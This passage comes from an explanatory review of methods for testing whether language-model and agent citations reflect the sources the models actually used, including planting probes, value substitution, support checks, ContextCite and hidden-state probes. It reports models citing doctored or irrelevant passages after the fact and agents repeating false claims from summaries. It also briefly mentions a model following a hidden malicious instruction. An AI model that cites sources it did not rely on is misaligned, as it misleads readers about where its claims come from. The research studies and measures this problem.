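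This method works only for facts that have changed recently. Old pages also remain online, so an agent that recommends someone who has died may have read an out-of-date article instead of relying on memory. The tester still has to check what the search returned.

### Claims without a number

Most statements can't be tested by changing a number in the source. About 70% of the short factual answers that Abbas and colleagues collected contained a value they could edit, but only 16.5% of the longer explanations did. Agents' reports are more like the explanations. For example, a conclusion that one treatment works better than another may draw on several sources and contain no number.

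A model can rewrite such claims, but someone has to check that each edit changes only the intended point. Yang and colleagues did this with five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, which agents requested from a second model. For instance, in the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, a type of language model, they changed its central mechanism from attention to convolution. On average, the 14 agents repeated the false claim from 40% of the summaries they received.

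The agents repeated the false claim 24% of the time for papers published before their training ended and 55% of the time for papers published afterwards. An agent that had not seen a paper in training had less reason to doubt another model's summary of it. Repeating the false claim also showed that the agent had relied on that summary, because the claim did not match the paper.

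## Moving a citation by copying a few words

Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for those words, then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited that passage. The passages it had originally cited were still in the context. This planting probe produced the 57% figure for doctored documents. Unlike value substitution, which tests whether an answer changes when its source does, it also works on statements without a number or name that software could replace.

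### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. They used 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, with five short passages for each. The probe had four steps:

1. The model answers the question and marks the phrase that each citation covers.
2. The researchers append one of these phrases, typically about four tokens long, to another passage.
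3. The model answers the same question with the doctored passage in its context.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model cites the doctored passage for it.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the words "Carl Weathers" stuck on the end. The model gave the same answer and cited all three.

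The test relies on a condition that faithful citations should meet: if the answer stays the same, adding an irrelevant document should not change what the model cites. The published version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), gives these counts:

| Passage that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Doctored passage cited | Rate |
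|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates exclude answers in which the phrase did not reappear, because those have no matching citation to compare. The 273 cases are 39% of all 702 tests.

In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations and added a third, rather than moving one. Command R+ cited about three passages for a typical statement, so it could cite the doctored passage without dropping a good one. A reader who followed all three links would still have found support.

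Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the doctored passages might support the answers. For the 273 cases in the second row, they ran the model again with only the doctored passage, and it produced the phrase 57 times, compared with 111 times when given only the passages it had originally cited. They concluded that most doctored passages did not contain the claim, although they had expected a number near zero for those passages and a higher one for the originals. In the 57 cases, the model may have answered from memory, or the planted words may have hinted at the answer, in which case the doctored passage did influence it.

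### A run without the planted words

A model may cite a doctored passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each planted run with a control run that left the words out:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage, with the planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B, again with five passages per question, but told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a citation to the doctored passage had to replace the original one rather than appear beside it. They planted the four consecutive words from each cited sentence that had the most letters.

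When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article about him. After the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", a *Batman* television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

The new answer may be worded differently, so the software looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the original one and checked which passage that sentence cited. The table shows the effect of planting, in percentage points, for three kinds of passage:

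| Question set | Retrieved but not cited | From an unrelated question | Cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 (52 of 371) | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 (29 of 319) | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 (64 of 433) | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 (25 of 864) | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The first column is their main measure. Its control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, and the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. For unrelated passages, they had to measure the control rate, which was 17 in 7,625 (0.2%) across all the models they tested.

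On the three question sets based on Wikipedia, planting moved 145 of 1,123 citations, or about one in eight (Khan and Bhuyan say roughly one in seven). The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, but the study can't show which difference explains this.

### A rate of 79–90% that meant nothing

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. In 79% to 90% of these cases, Qwen2.5-7B cited the doctored passage anywhere in its new answer, which would look like strong evidence that planting works if there were no control.

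But the high raw rate came entirely from how the researchers selected the passages. They chose passages that the original answer cited, so without the planted words the model would cite them 100% of the time. On QAMPARI, it cited 97 of 123 doctored passages, compared with all 123 in the control, so planting the words lowered the citation rate by 21 percentage points. It lowered the rate on the other three sets too.

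The last column of the table avoids this problem by counting only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words. The effects in that column are positive, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This flaw doesn't explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for similar passages, because they also checked whether the model cited the passage for the phrase they had planted. Their 57% came from passages the model had not cited at all. If Command R+ always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the control rate for those passages would be zero, as it was for Qwen.

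### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations harder to move. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning.

The agents' rewards depend mainly on the final answer. Search-R1 is rewarded when its answer exactly matches a reference answer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). The reward in *R-Search* (2025) also covers format and evidence. To score the evidence, a separate model answers the question from what the agent has collected, and the reward is higher if that answer is right. None of the three agents is rewarded for citing the passage that a sentence came from.

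These are the percentages of citations that moved to a passage the model had retrieved but not cited:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent showed a clear improvement. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. That difference was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages instead.

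The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the rate, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. RAGTruth had the most claims, and its confidence intervals allow an improvement of at most 0.7 points by Search-R1 or ReSearch, but the base model's rate there was only 2.9%.

The agents might also behave differently in normal use. They learned to run their own searches over several turns, but the researchers gave every model here the same five passages. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it had no model trained on the same data without it.

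Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe in training to penalise a model when its citation follows the planted words. This might make citations more faithful. But the planted words were always at the end of a passage, so a model might just learn to ignore stray words there.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to the doctored passage, the wording of the passages has affected which source the model cites, but this does not show that the answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him, or it may have known the name already. In either case, the citation could move if the model chose it by looking for matching words.

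Wallat and colleagues interpret such citations as post-rationalisation, but they acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Khan and Bhuyan mention that the model may instead have found support in the doctored passage, since they had told it to use only the supplied passages and the planted words did come from the claim. The plot summary was about an episode with the Joker and ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a model might reasonably take as support. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

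A moved citation also doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful. Before the words were planted, the model cited the article about Ledger, which supports the answer and may be where the model got it. A rate of 14% therefore means that planted words can move 14% of citations, not that 14% of citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

A citation that stays in place doesn't show that the model used the source either. A model that already has the answer can pick the passage that best supports it and keep citing that passage after someone has altered another one.

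*How Do LLMs Cite?* offers some evidence that models can choose citations separately from answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B one document with each question, and the model had to decide whether to cite it. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the document was either a sentence saying that Kampala is the capital or an irrelevant sentence. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this affected its tendency to start a citation.

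Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. That activity apparently reflected whether the word also appeared in the document. Copying the activity at the point where the model produced its answer had less effect than the researchers expected. Amplifying certain components also made the model supply more than 90% of its missing citations, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct.

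These results fit the idea that a model can take an answer from a document and still choose its citation by matching words. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they don't know how much answering and choosing a citation overlap. And the matching they found was between the document and the subject of the question, whereas the planting probe copies words from the answer.

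To use a moved citation as evidence of memory, a tester would need to know how often citations move when the answer comes from memory and how often they move when it comes from the passages. None of these studies measured those rates. If they were 16% and 12%, for example, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.3. The probe also can't show whether an agent opened a page, because the tester puts all the passages in the context.

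### Why the published rates differ

In an appendix, Abbas and colleagues compare the 12–57% that Wallat and colleagues reported with their own rates of 1.2–15.7% from value substitution. They give three reasons for the gap:

- The tests measure different things. Planting detects a citation to a passage that doesn't support the claim, while value substitution detects an answer that doesn't follow the passages.
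- The upper end of the 12–57% range comes from a test designed to provoke bad citations, not to estimate how common they are.
- Their own rates had been 12–22% before they corrected the dates left in passage titles.

The first reason is the most important. The second also applies to the lower end, since all three original tests used doctored passages. The third explains why their earlier results looked closer to those of Wallat and colleagues, but it does not suggest that the planting rates are too high, since planting does not depend on removing a fact from every passage.

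These reasons also leave a large gap between the two planting studies, which both used Natural Questions:

| Passage that received the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 12% | 10.8% |
| Relevant or retrieved, but not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

The rates for unrelated passages are similar, so Command R+ was not easier to mislead in every case. It may have been easier to mislead with relevant passages because it could cite several at once. A few matching words might be enough to add a relevant passage that had just missed being cited, whereas Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite a different passage.

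Other differences may have contributed. Wallat and colleagues planted the exact phrase that a citation covered, which was often the answer itself, while four words chosen by length might not include the answer. Command R+ also writes its answer first without citations and then again with them, which may make it more likely to match words. Neither study tested these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

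Even similar rates for the same model can describe different claims. With value substitution, Abbas and colleagues classified 8.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims as coming from memory, within the range Khan and Bhuyan found by planting. But when the model repeated the false date of 1967 for the first iPhone, value substitution classified the claim as following the passages. Copying a few words of that answer into another passage might still have moved the citation.

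## Support checks and model probabilities

Planting facts, editing values and copying words all require a tester to alter a source and run the model again. An outsider can rarely do this for a finished report, and a live system could not easily do it for every citation. Other methods don't change the wording of the sources. The simplest compares a statement with the page it cites. Others measure how the model's probabilities depend on its context, or examine its internal activity.

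### Checking whether the page supports the statement

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built an automated support check and applied it to reports from 14 models:

1. A parser finds each citation and pairs it with the sentence before it. If earlier sentences in the same passage have no citation, the parser applies the citation to them as well.
2. Software downloads the cited pages.
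3. "Link Works" records whether the page loads.
4. For "Relevant Content", a judge model reads the first 5,000 characters and decides whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
5. For "Fact Check", a judge model decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of pairs that passed the fact check ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). The parser's rule probably lowers the fact-check scores somewhat, since a writer who puts one citation at the end of a paragraph may mean it only for the last sentence.

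Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls. When it rose from 2 to 150, the share of pairs that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from different sources as they collected more of them. Whatever the cause, an agent that retrieves more can cite less accurately, so poor support is not a sign that it skipped its sources.

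To fill in the tables of statements and sources for *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgements. The tables gave them two measures:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a statement

If an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten possible pairings of a statement with a source that supports it, its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10. GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1% for accuracy and 87.5% for thoroughness. With ordinary web search, GPT-5 scored 31.4% and 17.9%, which puts its accuracy below the 40–80% range in the paper's summary. Individual verdicts are uncertain because the judge's correlation with human annotators was only 0.62.

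*DeepTRACE* also measures "source necessity", the share of an answer's listed sources needed to leave each supported statement with at least one supporting source. A source can be necessary in this sense even if the model never saw its text.

Both pipelines estimate whether a reader who follows a link will find support for the statement. They don't show where the model got the statement, and they can mislead in either direction. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A support check finds no source for that statement, although the model got it by misreading one.

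### Why support does not reveal memory

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a support check can pick out claims that a model wrote from memory. They used an entailment model, which is a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, and the labels from their value-substitution experiment. They scored each claim against each of its passages and kept the highest score.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The entailment model averaged 0.51 across the six language models, and each confidence interval included 0.5. Three other entailment models did little better. Checking only the passage the model cited gave 0.53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

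The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary use. If the passages and the model's memory are both accurate, claims from reading and claims from memory will both have a supporting passage, and even a perfect checker would give them the same verdict.

But it does not explain this experiment's result, because the entailment model read the edited passages. The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims that followed the context. Searching the passage for the value would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead gave the claims from memory a higher average score, 0.33 compared with 0.21, so its scores apparently did not reflect the mismatch in numbers.

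A better checker would have detected the mismatch, but only because someone had edited the passages. Without those edits, there would usually be no mismatch.

### Deleting parts of the context

If a passage led the model to its answer, removing the passage should make that answer less likely. Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time and measures the change:

score of passage i = log P(answer | question, all passages) − log P(answer | question, all passages except i)

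The tester feeds the model its original answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. If no passage has a high score, the answer may have come from memory.

ContextCite removes many parts of the context at once:

1. It splits the context into sentences and keeps or drops each one at random.
2. It measures the probability p of the original answer given the sentences that remain.
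3. It repeats this 32 to 256 times with different random selections.
4. It fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The variable v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 otherwise, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. A linear model suits the logarithm on the left better than p because the logarithm can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues could score a context of 98 sentences with 32 random selections.

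ContextCite works well when one part of the context is responsible for the answer. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

Both methods did poorly at detecting claims made from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.541 for leave-one-out and 0.507 for ContextCite with 64 random selections. Leave-one-out reached 0.667 on the smallest model, but that figure is based on only six claims from memory.

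A likely reason is redundancy. Suppose two passages give the same date, and the model gives that date with probability 0.9 if it has either or both and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though the answer depends on them. ContextCite sometimes drops both, so it detects an effect but splits it between them. Without the LASSO penalty, each passage would get a weight of 2.2, half of the 4.4 it would get if it were the only one with the date.

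Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents, where a chart and a sentence often give the same figure. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered the place where the benchmark located the answer. Between 76% and 94% of the answers were still correct. When the researchers covered every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% were. They also ran ContextCite on one model, and it gave the benchmark's location about a third of its normal score, with the rest going to the copies. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers chose documents that contained copies.

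Removing every copy of a fact from the document can show that an answer depends on that fact, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model read. The same problem arises when an agent finds a figure in a news story and cites the original study, if both are in its context.

When a model already knows what a source says, its memory acts as another copy of the source that a tester can't delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, further trained three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. For each question, they supplied three passages from those documents and three from outside the set. They tested whether four methods based on removing text, including ContextCite, could tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

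For three of the methods, including ContextCite, scores mostly fell once the model had learned the material, so a passage could look unimportant for that reason alone. But the labels in this test record whether a passage came from the training documents, not whether the model used it for its answer. Trinh and colleagues also had to invent the rules that turned each method's scores into a verdict, and other rules might work better.

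*Jevidence* (2026) also describes how leave-one-out fails when evidence is redundant and when the model doesn't need the document. In these cases, the paper's own method, which learns from leave-one-out scores, still finds the evidence that human annotators marked. That helps a reader verify an answer, but if the model could answer without the document, finding the right passage does not show that the model used it.

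### Comparing probabilities with and without the context

Another method removes all the passages together and looks only at the word or number in question. For a value v in the answer, such as a year, the contrast is

contrast = log P(v | question, passages, earlier words) − log P(v | question, earlier words)

The "earlier words" are the part of the answer before v, which stays the same in both calculations. Suppose a model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and that a village library opened in 1974, and that its passages contain both dates. With invented probabilities, and treating each year as a single token:

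| | Bridge, 1937 | Library, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passages | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probability without them | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Contrast | 0.18 | 3.87 |

The passages barely changed the probability of the bridge's date, because the model would probably have given that date without them. They made the library's date 48 times as likely. A low contrast between the probabilities with and without the passages therefore suggests that the model answered from memory.

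The version that Abbas and colleagues prefer compares entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

If the model without passages assigns equal probability to 50 opening years for the library, H is log 50, or 3.9. If it assigns 80% to 1937 and 20% to 1936 for the bridge, H is only 0.5. The passages then remove much more uncertainty about the library than about the bridge.

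The change in entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across the six models, and 0.78 on Qwen2.5-7B. The mean was the best of any method compared, tied with another measure that compares the same two distributions. Contrasts over a whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70, probably because only one of a dozen or so tokens carries the disputed value and the others dilute the signal.

The useful information comes from the run without the passages. Probabilities measured only with the passages present did no better than chance. In the example, the model gives both dates a probability of 0.96 when the passages are present, so we can't tell from that number which date it would have predicted without them.

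In these tests, the detector was also given the value to examine. In a real report, it would have to score every number and pick the most suspicious one. Doing this on Qwen2.5-7B reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67. The detector ranked the relevant number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

### What a model knew and what it used

A low contrast shows that the model could have answered without the passages, but not that it did. For example, a model that can give the Golden Gate Bridge's opening date without a source may still take the date from the passage it was given.

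In the value-substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 claims it could have answered without them. A detector that flagged every claim the model already knew would therefore have been wrong about those 191.

Knowing the answer is still weak evidence of using memory. The model knew the original value for 29 of its 35 claims from memory and 191 of its 390 claims from the passages, so the likelihood ratio is

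(29 / 35) ÷ (191 / 390) ≈ 1.7

This raises the probability that a claim came from memory, from about 8% to 13%. The entropy contrast had an AUROC of only 0.65 on the 220 claims the model already knew, compared with 0.81 on the claims it did not know. It works worst on well-known facts, where memory is the most plausible alternative to the source.

Even the 191 claims show only that the model follows a passage that contradicts its memory. They don't show whether it relies on the passage or its memory when the two agree. Abbas and colleagues regard separating what a model already knows from its use of a source as the main unsolved problem for methods of this kind.

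### When flagging a citation pays

A system could use such a detector to warn readers that a cited statement may have come from memory. Whether the warnings help depends on both the detector and how common such statements are.

Suppose a report system makes 1,000 cited claims and 82 come from memory, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose the detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which is about what an AUROC of 0.78 would allow. It then flags 49 claims from memory and 184 from the passages. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 49 / 233, or 21%.

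If 400 of the 1,000 claims came from memory, the same detector would flag 240 of those and 120 of the other 600, for a precision of 67%.

How much precision is enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let a false flag cost 1, for the time a reader spends checking a sound citation. Let c be the cost of leaving a claim from memory unflagged. If the precision is p, a flag saves c with probability p and wastes 1 with probability 1 − p:

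expected gain per flag = pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed claim is as bad as a false flag, a detector is worth using only if its precision exceeds 50%. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it is five times as bad, to 17%. The detector in the example has a precision of 21%, so it is worth using only if a missed claim is nearly four times as bad as a false flag.

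In the experiments, precision was at most 45% for all six models, so flagging did more harm than good when false flags and missed claims counted equally. When a missed claim counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. The reduction was less than 8% for each of the other five models, and three of them had no reduction. Qwen2.5-14B did better because more of its claims came from memory, not because the detector ranked them more accurately.

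### Reading the model's internal activity

The output probabilities may leave out information that exists inside the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to identify the source of an answer from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

They needed examples with only one possible source. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes

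P(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, w and b are learned during training, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, averaged over the two classes. Part of this score may come from the wording of the passages, since classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. On questions not seen in training, where the passage contradicted the model's memory, the probes scored 0.77 to 0.81.

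A probe might learn only to detect whether the answer appears in the context. To test this, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, so that the model still had to rely on memory. The probe's score fell to 0.72, so it had relied partly on this shortcut. The score of a more complex classifier fell to 0.54, close to guessing.

When the model could answer correctly without the passage and the passage also contained the answer, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. The researchers take this as a sign that models tend to use the context rather than what they learned in training. But the probe was not trained on such cases, and nobody knows their correct labels, even though these are the cases where an investigator most needs a reliable verdict.

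*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses another internal signal, the Parametric Knowledge Score, which measures how much a model's feed-forward layers contribute as it predicts each token. Many researchers think these layers hold much of what a model learned in training. A simpler option is to add up the model's attention to each source. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, this performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

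In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss altered a model's internal activity to see what controls citing. Disrupting one attention head, a component that carries information between words, removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite. Weakening a group of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Their method helps explain what makes one model cite, but it does not classify individual citations.

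### What access each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of checking one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support check | The report and the cited pages | One judgement per cited page |
| Leave-one-out | The context, and the probability the model gives a fixed answer | One run per passage, plus one |
| ContextCite | The same | 32 to 256 runs |
| Probability contrast | The same | Two runs |
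| Probe | The model's hidden states, and a classifier trained for that model | One run, after training |
| Altering internal activity | Full control of the model | Many paired runs |

An outsider can usually run only the support check on a commercial agent. The other methods need model probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't expose them. Researchers have therefore tested those methods mostly on small open models.

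Even with access to the probabilities, the tester would have to recreate the exact context in which the model wrote the statement, including every snippet, extract and note from another model. Only Anthropic could do this for an agent that relies on Claude's encrypted search results.
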